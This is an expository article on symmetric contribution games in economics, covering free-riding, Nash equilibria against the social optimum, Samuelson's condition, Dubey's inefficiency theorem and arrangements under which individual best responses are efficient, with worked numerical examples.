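# Free-riding and the social optimum in symmetric contribution games

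## Contribution games and the free-rider problem

A contribution game is a mathematical model of a group whose members each decide how much to give towards something that benefits all of them. The contribution may be money for a lighthouse, hours spent cleaning a shared flat, or dues to a trade union. The model comes from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists use it mainly to analyse the free-rider problem, in which members tend to give less than would be best for the group because each bears the whole cost of their contribution but receives only part of the benefit.

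The members usually pay for a public good. Textbooks define a public good as non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep out the people who did not pay. Street lighting has both properties. A theatre performance is non-rival, but the theatre can turn people away at the door. Nobody can fence off fish in the open sea, but a fish that one boat catches is gone for the others. Cullity, in *The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists eight features that writers have used to define public goods and finds no two of them equivalent. He also warns against tying the free-rider problem too closely to public goods. Tax-funded health care is rival, and a clinic could refuse patients, yet people still have a reason to dodge the taxes that pay for it. A contribution game requires only that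 one member's contribution benefits the others.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

A game has players, and a set of choices and a payoff for each player. The payoff is a number measuring how good the result is for that player. In a contribution game, each player chooses how much to contribute, and we can think of payoffs as money. The game is symmetric if swapping any two players changes nothing but their names. We can then write u(x; y) for the payoff of a player who contributes x while every other player contributes y. The basic theory assumes that players care only about their own payoffs.

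A group of four will serve as the running example. Every unit that anyone gives is worth 2 to each member, the giver included. Giving x costs the giver x²/2, so each further unit is more of a strain than the last. A member's payoff is therefore twice the total contributions minus half the square of their own:

u(x; y) = 2(x + 3y) − x²/2

A member's best response is the contribution that maximises their own payoff, given what the others give. The part of the payoff that depends on the member's contribution x is 2x − x²/2, which equals 2 − ½(x − 2)² and is therefore largest at x = 2. The others' contributions add 6y, but the member receives that amount whatever they give, so it doesn't affect their choice. The best response is 2 whether the others give nothing, 2 or 8. Giving 2 is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do.

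In a Nash equilibrium, each member's contribution is a best response to the others', so no member can gain by changing their own contribution alone. The group of four has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which everybody gives 2, the total is 8, and each member earns 2 × 8 − ½ × 2² = 14.

More often, the best response depends on what the others do. Prajapati (2025), in *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory*, considers two roommates who each have ten hours a week to divide between cleaning the room, which both enjoy, and reading, which only the reader enjoys. With the preferences he assumes, a roommate's best response is to clean for (10 − 2z)/3 hours when the other cleans for z hours. This is 3⅓ hours if the other does no cleaning and zero if the other cleans for five hours. Each roommate's choice is a best response to the other's only when both clean for 2 hours,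 which is the Nash equilibrium. Both would be better off if each cleaned for 3⅓ hours.

### The social optimum and the temptation to leave it

The social optimum, or efficient contribution, is the set of contributions that maximises the sum of all members' payoffs. In the group of four, a unit from one member is worth 2 to each person, or 8 in total, and only the giver bears the cost. A contribution of x therefore adds 8x − x²/2 = 32 − ½(x − 8)² to the group's total payoff, which is largest at x = 8. If everybody gives 8, contributions total 32 and each member earns 2 × 32 − ½ × 8² = 32, more than double the equilibrium payoff of 14.

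If three members give 8 and the fourth drops back to 2, contributions fall to 26 and the fourth member earns 2 × 26 − 2 = 50. The fourth member saves 30 in cost and loses only 12 in benefit. Each of the other three also loses 12, falling from 32 to 20, so the group loses 18 overall. This is free-riding, which means giving less than the efficient contribution because others bear part of the loss. All four members have the same incentive, and if they all act on it, they are back at 14 each.

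The free-rider problem arises because contributors ignore the benefit to others. One more unit from a member adds 2 to the payoff of each of the three others, for a total of 6, which economists call the marginal external effect. For smooth payoffs in general, comparing two derivatives shows how far ignoring this effect moves the best response from the optimum.

### The linear game of the laboratory

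Experimenters mostly use a simpler version. Four people receive 20 tokens each and decide privately how many to put into a common pool. A token that a player keeps is worth one token to that player. A token in the pool pays 0.4 to every one of the four, including those who put in nothing:

payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (all contributions)

The 0.4 is the marginal per-capita return, m, which is the amount each member gets back from one unit in the pool. A player who pools a token gets back 0.4 and so loses 0.6 whatever the others do, which means the best response is always to keep everything. This is a corner solution because it is the lowest contribution the rules allow. For the group, however, the same token returns 1.6. This conflict between individual and group interest arises for any m between ¼ and 1. Above 1, each player would gain by contributing, and below ¼, the four players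 together would get back less than they put in.

If everyone keeps their tokens, each earns 20. If everyone gives all 20, the pool holds 80 and each earns 32. A lone free rider who keeps 20 tokens while the others give theirs collects 0.4 × 60 = 24 from the pool on top, and so earns 44. (That full cooperation pays 32 here and 32 in the running example is a coincidence.)

| Contributions | One member's payoff | Each other member's payoff | Total payoff |
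|---|---|---|---|
| Running example: all give 2 | 14 | 14 | 56 |
| Running example: all give 8 | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| Running example: one gives 2, the others 8 | 50 | 20 | 110 |
| Running example: one gives 8, the others 2 | −4 | 26 | 74 |
| Linear game: all keep | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Linear game: all give 20 | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| Linear game: one keeps, the others give 20 | 44 | 24 | 116 |
| Linear game: one gives 20, the others keep | 8 | 28 | 92 |

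Real players usually put something into the pool, and experimenters compare their contributions with the prediction of zero. If each player can only give everything or nothing, the linear game is a multi-party Prisoner's Dilemma: holding back is best for each player whatever the others do, yet all of them prefer everyone giving to everyone holding back. Cullity points out that free-rider problems need not take this form. The roommates' problem doesn't, since each of them does better by cleaning if the other does nothing. He also uses the word "free-riding" more narrowly than economists often do. On his account, when all four players keep their tokens they have a free-rider problem, but none of them is free-riding, because there is no good to benefit from.

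### Two meanings of "efficient"

"Efficient" here means producing the largest total payoff. Economists often use the word in a weaker sense, which comes from Vilfredo Pareto. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. The outcome with the largest total payoff is always Pareto efficient, because a change that helped one member and hurt none would raise the total.

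Many other outcomes are also Pareto efficient. In the linear game, one such outcome has a single player keeping everything while the others give everything. The free rider then earns 44, the most any player can earn, and any change would lower those earnings. However, the total is 116 instead of 128, and the free rider benefits from contributions that only the other three make. The outcome in which everyone keeps their tokens is not Pareto efficient, since all four would earn more if all gave.

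Adding payoffs makes sense only if a unit counts the same whoever receives it. This is a mild assumption when members are identical and payoffs are in money. Under it, the two standards also agree once members can pay one another. If the free rider gave 20 tokens like everybody else, the other three would each gain 8. Each could then pay the free rider 4, which would restore the free rider to 44 and leave the others with 28 each instead of 24.

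### Where the idea comes from

The classic early statement of the free-rider problem is in *Of the origin of government*, a section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the whole project will collapse if he fails to do his part. A thousand people cannot, he argued, because so many people find it hard to agree on a plan and carry it out, and because each of them looks for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others". Only the second reason is free-riding, though Hume did not separate the two. His answer to both was government, whose magistrates have an interest in getting bridges and harbours built.

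Economists recognized the problem much later. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, an article for the New Palgrave dictionary of economics, credits the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell with the discipline's first clear understanding of public goods. In *A New Principle of Just Taxation*, an 1896 essay that appeared in English only in 1958, Wicksell sought a practical way to make taxation as just as it can be. He proposed that the state should normally undertake only spending that could win nearly unanimous consent, given a suitable division of the taxes.

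Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, traces the first clear English account of free-riding to a long footnote in a 1939 article by Richard Musgrave. Earlier writers had noticed that some people might enjoy public services without paying their share, and one had set these people aside as a "pathological" group. Musgrave supposed, for the sake of argument, that everybody behaved this way, though he did not believe people were really so selfish. When many people share the cost of a service, any one of them can pay less without noticeably reducing the service or provoking reprisals, but if they all do so, the service shrinks. James Buchanan brought the phrase "free rider" into public finance in 1964, and in 1969 Musgrave became the first to define public goods by the two properties that textbooks now use.

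Paul Samuelson's three-page 1954 paper derived the mathematical condition for the best supply of what he called collective consumption goods: the sum of what one more unit is worth to each person should equal what the unit costs. He also saw that a market would not reach this supply, because each person has a selfish interest in giving "false signals", that is, in pretending to care less about the good than they do. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017), a post on an economic sociology website, reproduces the passage. Geoffrey Brennan's foreword to Buchanan's *The Demand and Supply of Public Goods* (1968) traces both Samuelson's treatment and Buchanan's back to Wicksell.

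In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) extended Samuelson's argument about public spending to unions, cartels, farm lobbies and any other group with a common interest. He argued that, unless the group is quite small or somebody applies coercion or a special inducement, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". Many social scientists had assumed that such groups act for their common good much as individuals act for their own. According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, Olson's claim soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

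The name fits the linear game better than it fits Olson, who made an exception for small groups. He expected some voluntary giving in them, though in most cases less than the best level for the group, as when four people give 2 each instead of 8. His later article attributes the effect of size to dilution, since each of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit of acting, and each of a million gets a millionth. That holds if the members divide a fixed benefit from each unit. If the good is non-rival and every newcomer enjoys it in full, a larger group instead widens the gap between what members give and what is efficient. When the running example grows from four members to ten, each still gives 2, because a unit is still worth 2 to its giver, but the efficient contribution rises from 8 to 20.

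### Free-riding and the overuse of a commons

People often discuss free-riding alongside the tragedy of the commons, Garrett Hardin's 1968 name for the ruin of a resource that everyone may use freely. Cullity treats the tragedy as a kind of free-rider problem in which the good is lasting access to the resource and the contribution is restraint. This classification is reasonable, but commons games differ from contribution games. A commons is rival, so what one user takes harms the others, and people typically take too much rather than contribute too little.

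Suppose four herders share a pasture on which each animal is worth 40 minus the total number grazing. If the other three graze 24 animals between them, a herder with h animals earns h(16 − h), which is largest at h = 8. In equilibrium, each therefore grazes 8 animals and earns 64, although each would earn 100 if they all grazed 5. If the others keep to 5 each, a herder who grazes 12 earns 156 and reduces each of the others' earnings to 65. A herder's best response is 8 animals when the others graze 8 each, but 12 or 13 when they graze 5 each, so restraint by some makes it more profitable for the rest to graze more. In the running example, by contrast, a member's best response is to give 2 however much the others give.

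## The derivative conditions for best response and social optimum

The same two derivatives explain why the herders overuse their pasture and why the group of four underfunds its good. Both are derivatives of a member's payoff u(x; y), where x is the member's own contribution and y is the common contribution of the others. The first, u1, is the rate at which the payoff changes as the member raises x and y stays fixed. The second, u2, is the rate at which it changes as all the others raise y together and x stays fixed. In the group of four, where u(x; y) = 2(x + 3y) − x²/2, the derivatives are u1 = 2 − x and u2 = 6.

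### The two conditions

Suppose everybody gives x*, an amount strictly between the lowest and highest contributions allowed. Economists call such a point interior. If u1 is positive there, each member gains by giving a little more, and if it is negative, by giving a little less. An interior symmetric Nash equilibrium therefore needs

u1(x*; x*) = 0

At a corner, a player can change their contribution in only one direction, so the derivative need not be zero. In the linear game, u1 is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, but players cannot gain by giving less because they already give nothing.

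For the group, write V(x) = u(x; x), the payoff of each member when all n of them give x. The group's total is nV(x), which is largest where V is. When everybody gives more at once, both numbers in u move, so the slope of V is V′(x) = u1(x; x) + u2(x; x). If the best common contribution x° is interior, it needs

u1(x°; x°) + u2(x°; x°) = 0

For the group of four, the equilibrium condition is 2 − x = 0, which gives x = 2, and the optimum condition is (2 − x) + 6 = 0, which gives x = 8. On the pasture, a herder with x animals earns x(40 − x − 3y) when the other three have y each, so the derivatives in x and y are u1 = 40 − 2x − 3y and u2 = −3x. Setting x = y, the equilibrium condition u1 = 0 becomes 40 − 5x = 0, which gives 8 animals per herder, and the optimum condition u1 + u2 = 0 becomes 40 − 8x = 0, which gives 5.

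V compares only outcomes in which everyone contributes the same amount, but the best outcome may be unequal, for instance when one person's effort is enough for everyone. No unequal outcome can beat the best equal one if the group's total payoff is concave in the whole list of contributions, meaning that the total at the average of two lists is never below the average of their totals. Averaging an unequal list over every possible reassignment of its contributions among the members gives an equal split. Each reassignment has the same total payoff, so by concavity the equal split's total is at least as high.

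### Why u2 equals the marginal external effect

The derivative u2 is what a member gains when each of the others gives one more unit. The marginal external effect is what the others gain in total when only that member gives one more unit. Symmetry makes the two equal when everybody gives the same amount. Let q be what one more unit from one member adds to the payoff of one other member. Then u2 is (n − 1)q, because the member gains q from each of the n − 1 others, and the marginal external effect is also (n − 1)q, because each of the others gains q from the member. In the group of four, q is 2 and both are 6.

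The optimum condition counts the effect of another unit on both the giver and everyone else, while the best-response condition counts only the effect on the giver. The two conditions give the same contribution exactly when u2 = 0 at the optimum, provided that a member's own payoff is highest where its slope is zero. When everybody in the group of four gives 8, the last unit lowers its giver's payoff by 6 on balance and raises the others' combined payoff by 6, so the group is indifferent to that unit but the giver would rather keep it.

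### Too little or too much

In equilibrium u1 is zero, so V′(x*) = u2. Everyone would therefore gain if all contributed slightly more when the external effect is positive, or slightly less when it is negative. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, used this pair of conditions to explain how an economy can settle at too low a level of activity. They proved that a symmetric equilibrium with a non-zero external effect is inefficient, and that if the effect is positive, some higher common contribution is a local maximum of V.

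If V is single-peaked, rising up to x° and falling after it, a positive slope at x* implies that contributions are below the optimum. Without this condition, x* could lie beyond x°, on the way up to a lower local peak. V is single-peaked in both the group of four, where V(x) = 8x − x²/2, and the pasture, where V(x) = 40x − 4x².

A game that fails it is easy to build. Let contributions run from 0 to 5, with

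u(x; y) = 2(y − 3)² − ½(x − 4)²

Each member does best to give 4 whatever the others do, and the others' contributions are worth least to her at 3 each. In equilibrium everyone gives 4 and earns 2. The external effect there is u2 = 4(4 − 3) = 4, so everyone would be better off if all gave 4.1. If all give 5, each earns 7.5, but if all give nothing, each earns 10. The sign of u2 therefore gives the right direction for a small change, even though the best common contribution is below the equilibrium level of 4.

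The same game shows why the two equations need second-order conditions. The slope of V is 3x − 8, so u1 + u2 = 0 at x = 2⅔, where each member earns −⅔. That is the worst common contribution in the game. A zero slope marks a peak only if the slope is falling as it passes through zero. For a member's own choice this means u11 < 0, where u11 is the rate at which u1 changes as the member gives more. For the group it means

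V″ = u11 + 2u12 + u22 < 0

Here u22 is the rate at which u2 changes as the others give more, and u12 is positive when more giving by the others makes a member's own giving more worthwhile. In the bridge game u11 = −1, so each member's choice is a maximum. But u22 = 4 and V″ = 3, so any point where V′ = 0 is a minimum of V. Having u11 < 0 at a single point shows only that no small change raises a member's payoff, though a large one might. If u11 is negative everywhere, a local best response is a best response.

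If the external effect is positive everywhere, not just at the equilibrium, the best common contribution x° cannot be below the equilibrium x*, even if V has more than one peak. Suppose x° were below x*. A member who gives x° would prefer the others to give x*, because others' giving always helps. When the others give x*, the member does at least as well by giving x* too, because that is a best response. Everyone would therefore be better off at x* than at x°, which contradicts the assumption that x° is the best common contribution.

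### The factor n and Samuelson's condition

Most models of public goods split the payoff into a benefit that depends on the total G and a private cost that depends on the member's own contribution: b(G) − c(x). Write b′ for the benefit of one more unit to one member and c′ for its cost to the giver. Then u1 = b′(G) − c′(x), and u2 = (n − 1)b′(G). The conditions become

equilibrium: b′(G) = c′(x)

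optimum: n × b′(G) = c′(x)

Each member weighs the cost of another unit against their own benefit from it, while the social optimum depends on the benefit to all n members. If another unit is costly, b′ and u2 must both be positive at an interior optimum, so such an optimum cannot be an equilibrium in a group of two or more. If b′ never rises as G grows and c′ rises with x, V has a single peak and equilibrium contributions are below the social optimum.

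The second line is a special case of Samuelson's 1954 condition for public goods. A person's marginal rate of substitution is the amount of private goods they would give up for one more unit of the public good, and the condition requires everyone's rates to add up to the unit's cost in private goods. With payoffs in money, each person's rate is b′, so n equal rates add up to n × b′. At a voluntary equilibrium, each contributor instead sets their own rate equal to the cost. The lecture notes *Public Goods* (2017) show that in the two-person case with a unit cost of 1, the rates then add up to 2 instead of the 1 that Samuelson's condition requires.

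Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, describes the step as adding demand vertically instead of horizontally. Samuelson's examples were bread, where we add up the loaves each person would buy at a given price, and an outdoor circus, where we add up what each person would pay for the same show. He traced the theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years.

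His model is more general than b(G) − c(x) in that the amount people would pay for the good depends on how much money they have. The condition therefore holds at infinitely many efficient outcomes, and he needed an ethical judgement about the distribution of welfare to choose among them. When payoffs are in money, a unit is worth the same to its users whoever paid for it, so the efficient total does not depend on how the money is divided.

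The full factor n also assumes that the good is non-rival. Stephen Enke objected in 1955 that most of what governments provide is at least partly rival, since a driver enjoys a highway more when other people stay at home. Samuelson agreed that his model was an extreme case. Bread is the opposite extreme. Buchanan points out in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter of his 1968 book, that nobody else places any marginal value on your loaf. The sum of marginal values then has only one non-zero term, so the group's condition is the one the buyer already meets in the market.

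### An example with diminishing returns

In the running example, every unit is worth 2 to each member, no matter how many there already are. More realistically, the first street lamp is worth more than the fortieth. Suppose each of four members gets the benefit b(G) = 10G − ½G², and each unit costs its giver 4. The next unit is then worth 10 − G to each member.

| Total G | Value of one more unit to each member | Value to all four | Cost of the unit | Payoff each, costs shared equally |
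|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 28 | 4 | 22.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 36 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 40.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 40 |

In equilibrium, members stop giving when 10 − G = 4, at a total of 6. The group's total payoff is highest when 4(10 − G) = 4, at a total of 9. If members share the cost equally, each gives 1.5 and earns 42 − 6 = 36 in equilibrium, but would give 2.25 and earn 49.5 − 9 = 40.5 at the optimum.

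At the social optimum, each member can gain by giving less. If three members give the optimal 2.25 each, their total is 6.75. Once the total passes 6, giving another unit lowers a member's own payoff, so the fourth member's best response is to give nothing and earn about 44.7. The other three then earn about 35.7 each, less than in the equilibrium. Unlike in the running example, a member's best response here depends on what the others give. While the others' total is below 6, each unit they add reduces the member's best response by exactly one unit.

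In *An example of public goods*, Spiegel solves the two-person version with a unit cost of 1 and a general starting value Z in place of 10. The equilibrium total is Z − 1 and the efficient total is Z − ½. For a group of n people and a unit cost of c, the equilibrium total is Z − c and the efficient total is Z − c/n. As the group of four grows, it keeps providing 6 units, while the efficient total rises from 9 towards 10, where one more unit is worth nothing to anyone. The shortfall stays below 4 units, but the group's loss in payoffs grows without limit because more and more people go without those units.

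### Why linear costs leave open who pays

With a constant unit cost, the condition 10 − G = 4 depends only on the total contribution, so every way of dividing 6 units among the four members is a Nash equilibrium. In one asymmetric equilibrium, one member gives all 6 units and earns 42 − 24 = 18, while the others give nothing and earn 42 each. No member can gain by changing their contribution alone, since the next unit is worth exactly what it costs them. Similarly, any division of 9 units is socially optimal, because the total payoff is the same however the units are divided.

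If c′ increases even slightly with a member's own contribution, two members who give different amounts have different marginal costs but the same marginal benefit. They cannot both be at a best response, so all members give the same amount in equilibrium.

Incomes can have a similar effect. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian let people divide their wealth between private consumption and gifts to a public good. Each pound given is a pound less to consume, and people who have already given a lot miss the next pound more. Under weak assumptions the model has exactly one equilibrium. A small redistribution among the givers leaves the total unchanged, because those who gain give correspondingly more and those who lose give less. Larger redistributions can change who gives, and therefore the total.

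### Dubey's theorem

The models so far all have payoffs of a convenient form, but their inefficiency is not due to that form. Game theorists had long taken the Prisoner's Dilemma as a sign of this, and Dubey (1983), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, called it part of the field's "folklore" and proved it.

The theorem covers games with two or more players whose payoffs are twice continuously differentiable, meaning that neither the payoffs nor their slopes have jumps or kinks. Each player chooses from a simplex. If the choice is a single number, the simplex is the interval from 0 to 1, and its vertices are the two end points. If a player divides a budget of at most 1 between two goods, the simplex is a triangle, and its vertices are giving nothing and putting the whole budget into either good. A mixture of the two goods that uses up the budget lies on an edge but not at a vertex.

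Dubey proved that for generic payoffs the game has finitely many Nash equilibria, and that if one of them is efficient, at least one player is at a vertex. Generic means that these games form an open and dense set, so every game close enough to one in the set is also in it, and an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can bring any other game into it. Efficient here means Pareto efficient, a weaker condition than maximising the total, so at a generic interior equilibrium some other outcome would help somebody and hurt nobody. Dubey also proved that for generic payoffs, at most one player is away from a vertex in a strong equilibrium, where no group of players can gain by changing their choices together.

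The proof works by counting equations. Suppose each of n players chooses one number, and consider the n-by-n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of player i's payoff with respect to player j's choice. In an interior equilibrium, no player's choice has a first-order effect on their own payoff, so the n diagonal entries are zero. In an interior efficient outcome, some weighted sum of the rows is zero, with nonnegative weights that are not all zero, because otherwise some small joint change in choices would raise every player's payoff.

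For the group of four at the optimum, the diagonal entries are −6 and all the others are 2, so with equal weights each column adds up to −6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 0. In equilibrium the diagonal entries are 0 and the others are still 2, so no positive weights make every column add up to 0. In general, an efficient equilibrium has to satisfy the n diagonal equations and at least one more, with only n unknowns. Typically there is no solution, just as three lines drawn at random in a plane do not meet in one point. Dubey made "typically" precise with the transversality theorem from differential topology. The theorem applies because adding a tiny linear term to each player's payoff can shift the table in any direction, and so can break any coincidence that lets all the equations hold at once.

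He illustrates the result with two players who each choose a number from 0 to 1. Each has a favourite pair of numbers and loses the squared distance between it and the actual pair. If the first player favours (0.2, 0.6) and the second (0.6, 0.2), each sets their own number to the value they like best, so the outcome is (0.2, 0.2) and each loses 0.16. At (0.4, 0.4) each would lose only 0.08. An interior equilibrium is efficient here only if the players agree exactly about one of the numbers.

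Now suppose the first player favours (−0.5, 0.5) and the second favours (−0.2, 0.8). The equilibrium is (0, 0.8), with the first player at a vertex, and it is efficient. The first player would like the second number to be lower but has nothing to offer in return, because raising the first number would hurt both players. This remains true under small changes in the players' preferences.

Dubey extended the theorem to games where players have finitely many options and may randomise. The vertices are then the non-random choices, so in a generic game at least one player in an efficient equilibrium does not randomise, and in a strong equilibrium nobody randomises. *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (2015) shows that if a strong equilibrium of a two-player game involves randomising, every outcome that could result must be Pareto efficient. This need not hold with three or more players.

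### What the theorem leaves open for symmetric games

Symmetric games are rare among all games, since almost any small change in one player's payoff destroys the symmetry. A property that holds for most games may therefore fail for every symmetric one. Dubey (1978), in *Finiteness and Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, an earlier version of the paper, warned that results for either the whole space of games or a special class "yield no information about the other".

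A direct argument covers symmetric interior equilibria. The table of derivatives at such an equilibrium has zeros on the diagonal and the same number q everywhere else, so weights of the required kind exist only if q = 0. Efficiency therefore requires u2 = 0 as well as u1 = 0, which gives two equations in the single unknown x. If a game satisfies both, adding a tiny multiple of the others' contributions to every member's payoff keeps the game symmetric and leaves best responses unchanged, but it makes u2 nonzero, so the equilibrium is no longer efficient.

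The theorem does not measure the size of the loss. If u2 is close to zero and V has a single, well-rounded peak, the equilibrium is close to the optimum and the members lose very little. The theorem also does not apply to a game that breaks one of its assumptions.

In some equilibria, a player contributes either nothing or everything. In the linear game with m above 1, for example, all players contribute everything, which is also best for the group. The derivatives of individual and group payoff are both still positive at the upper limit on contributions. A small enough change in m does not affect anyone's choice.

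Other games have special payoffs, for which u2 is zero at an interior optimum. This happens if all members receive the same payoff, so what is best for one is best for all, or if a contribution's good and bad effects on the other members cancel out. The continuum of equilibria under linear costs is special in the same sense, because generic games have finitely many equilibria.

The remaining cases involve kinks in the payoff function. In a weakest-link game the smallest contribution sets the amount of the good, and Cooper and John note that their derivative analysis does not directly apply. When all members give the same amount, a member gains nothing by giving more, but giving less reduces the good for everyone. The payoff therefore has different slopes to the left and right of the common contribution. Two inequalities replace the equation u1 = 0, and a range of contributions can satisfy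 them, including the efficient one.

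## Smooth games in which the best response is already efficient

A member who ignores the benefit to others can still contribute the efficient amount. By Dubey's theorem, this is rare for contributions strictly between the lowest and highest allowed, because the marginal external effect must be zero at the optimum. But people do not choose their games at random, and arrangements such as friends splitting bills or fishing crews pooling their catch can bring the best response to the optimum.

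### Benefits that run out before the giver stops

Suppose four neighbours each tend a front garden. An owner who spends x hours on their garden gets 8x − x²/2 from it, net of the effort. Each of the other three gains min(x, 5), which is one unit for each of the first five hours and nothing after that, because they do not notice the finer touches.

The slope of an owner's own net benefit is 8 − x, so the best response is 8 hours. The slope of the group's net benefit is 11 − x for the first five hours and 8 − x after that. It stays positive until x = 8, so the optimum is also 8 hours. Each owner then gets 32 from their own garden and 15 from the other three. Spillovers make up 60 of the group's total of 188, but the best response is still efficient because its efficiency depends only on u2 at 8 hours, where u2 is zero.

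If the neighbours notice everything up to the tenth hour, the best response is still 8 hours but the optimum is 10. The ninth and tenth hours lower the owner's payoff by 2 and raise the others' combined payoff by 6. Each would earn 60 if everyone worked 10 hours, compared with 56 at 8.

Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962), in *Externality*, distinguished these two situations by calling an external effect Pareto-relevant if changing the activity could make the affected person better off without making the acting person worse off. When the neighbours stop noticing after five hours, no such change exists. When they stop after ten, the three of them could pay the owner 3 for two more hours, and everybody would gain. According to Marciano (2010), in *Why markets do not fail*, the article was a reaction to Ronald Coase's "The Problem of Social Cost", which argued that the people affected by an external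 effect can often bargain their way to an efficient result. Coase's article became famous, but few economists noticed Buchanan and Stubblebine's.

Buchanan and Stubblebine also pointed out that external effects can remain in an efficient outcome. When everybody in the running example gives 8, another unit from one member would still help the others, but by no more than it would hurt the giver, so the members cannot gain by bargaining.

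A post on the economics site Knowledge Problem tests whether an external effect is relevant by asking whether a gardener would plant more flowers if a delighted neighbour handed over $20. If not, the payment is only a transfer. The payment has to depend on the extra flowers, though, since an outright gift doesn't change the gardener's reasons for planting. With smooth payoffs, a very small payment is enough, because at the best response of 8 hours, gardening for another tenth of an hour lowers the gardener's payoff by only 0.005. So if the neighbours care at all about the next few minutes of gardening, the external effect is relevant, however keen the gardener already is.

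Haddock (2003) argues in *Irrelevant Internalities, Irrelevant Externalities, and Irrelevant Anxieties* that irrelevant effects are common and that economists concede the case for taxes and subsidies too easily. He imagines a rancher deciding how much of her island to keep as forest. Sailors admire the trees from offshore, and she cannot charge them. If the sailors would gain nothing from more forest than she keeps for her own benefit, she keeps the right amount for everyone.

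His argument relies on people having different tastes, so that the few who care most provide enough to satisfy everybody else. In a symmetric game everyone has the same tastes, so the effect can be irrelevant only if each member still gains from contributing more after the others have stopped gaining from it. This is plausible for gardens but impossible with a pure public good, because each unit is worth as much to everyone else as to its giver.

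### Limits on what members can give

With n players, the linear game poses a dilemma only when m is strictly between 1/n and 1. Above that range, giving everything is both the best response and efficient, and below it the same is true of keeping everything. With four players, there is also no dilemma when m is exactly 1, because a player earns the same whatever they give and giving everything is one of many best responses, or when m is exactly ¼, because the group's total payoff is the same whatever players give and keeping everything is one of many optimal outcomes.

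Experimenters have also run the game with m above 1, where players lose money by keeping tokens. The range of low values of m at which everyone should keep their tokens shrinks as the group grows, and a group of a hundred players has a dilemma whenever m is between 0.01 and 1.

A budget limit can also make the best response efficient in games with rising costs. Without a limit, each member of the group of four would give 2, while the social optimum would be 8 each. If each member has only 1.5 to spend, giving all of it is both the best response and the social optimum. With a budget of 5, members still give 2, but the social optimum is 5 each.

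When the external effect is positive and both payoffs are single-peaked, as they are in these examples, we need to check only one slope at each end of the range. At the upper limit, we check the member's own slope, u1. If the member would gain from giving more there, so would the group. At the lower limit, we check the group's slope, u1 + u2. If the group would lose from the first unit, so would the member.

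A kink inside the range can stop members in the same way. Agbo and Zabsonré, in *Why and how a well-intended (local) government can hide information from citizens*, note that people in African towns and villages often repair roads and put up makeshift bridges themselves. In their model, residents divide a common stock of resources between private goods, such as cars, and a public good, such as roads. Another car is worth having only while there is enough road for it, so residents stop adding cars where crowding begins. Agbo and Zabsonré conclude that a planner would stop there too.

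The conclusion holds only if, just before the roads become crowded, another unit of cars is worth at least as much to its owner as the road it displaces is worth to all the residents together. Agbo and Zabsonré report only that it is worth more than the road is worth to one resident. This explains why the residents stop where they do, but if the condition for the whole group fails, the group would be better off with fewer cars and more road. In the linear game, the group condition requires m to be at most 1/n on the uncrowded side, not just below 1.

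### Pooling costs as well as benefits

In the running example, the members share the benefits of every contribution, but each bears the cost of their own. Suppose they add up the costs as well and each pay a quarter of the bill. A member's payoff becomes

u(x; y) = 2(x + 3y) − (x² + 3y²)/8

Another unit is still worth only 2 to its giver, but the giver now pays x/4 for it instead of x. Setting 2 − x/4 = 0 gives a best response of 8, which is the efficient contribution. A member who drops to 2 while the others give 8 now earns 27.5, less than the 32 from staying at 8. With separate costs, the same move raised the member's earnings to 50. The external effect is now u2 = 6 − 3y/4. It is zero at y = 8, where a member's gain from the others' last units equals the member's share of their cost.

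Each payoff is now a quarter of the group's total, so a member who maximises their own payoff also maximises the total. The four herders can use the same arrangement. Their animals cost nothing to graze, so if they pool the proceeds, each gets a quarter of H(40 − H), where H is the total number of animals. This is largest at H = 20, the efficient number. When each herder keeps their own proceeds, they graze 32 animals in total.

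To pool costs, a group has to know what each member's costs were. It can easily check receipts for paint, but measuring how tired someone got from painting is much harder.

Contributing may also have no private cost. Kamo (2009), in *Nash Equilibrium Allocations in a Multiple Public Goods Economy*, studied contributions that have no private use, like a budget that a committee member may spend only on shared facilities. If there is only one public good, everyone gives everything and the outcome is optimal. Members could disagree about which goods to fund when there are several, but Kamo proved that the equilibrium is optimal if they all have the same preferences.

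In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, whose 1972 book developed the economic theory of teams, pointed out that the best outcome of such a game is always a Nash equilibrium. If one player could gain by deviating from it, everyone would gain, so it would not be the best outcome. This holds for continuous contributions as well as for a finite list of options. However, an equilibrium is not always the best outcome. If two friends care most about meeting, both going to the worse of two cafés is also an equilibrium.

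The best outcome may also require identical players to do different things, and they may have no way to decide who does what. In a 1998 paper on juries, Andrew McLennan showed that if all players must use the same strategy, which may be mixed (a rule for choosing at random), the best strategy for them to share is also an equilibrium.

In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) extended this result from the best shared strategy to any shared strategy that can't be improved by a small change made by all players together. In a symmetric team, any such strategy is a Nash equilibrium. They illustrate this with two identical taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if both go to the same one. The best shared strategy is for each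 taxi to choose a group by tossing a coin, which gives 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can do better by changing its strategy alone, because if one tosses a coin, the average is 1.5 whatever the other does.

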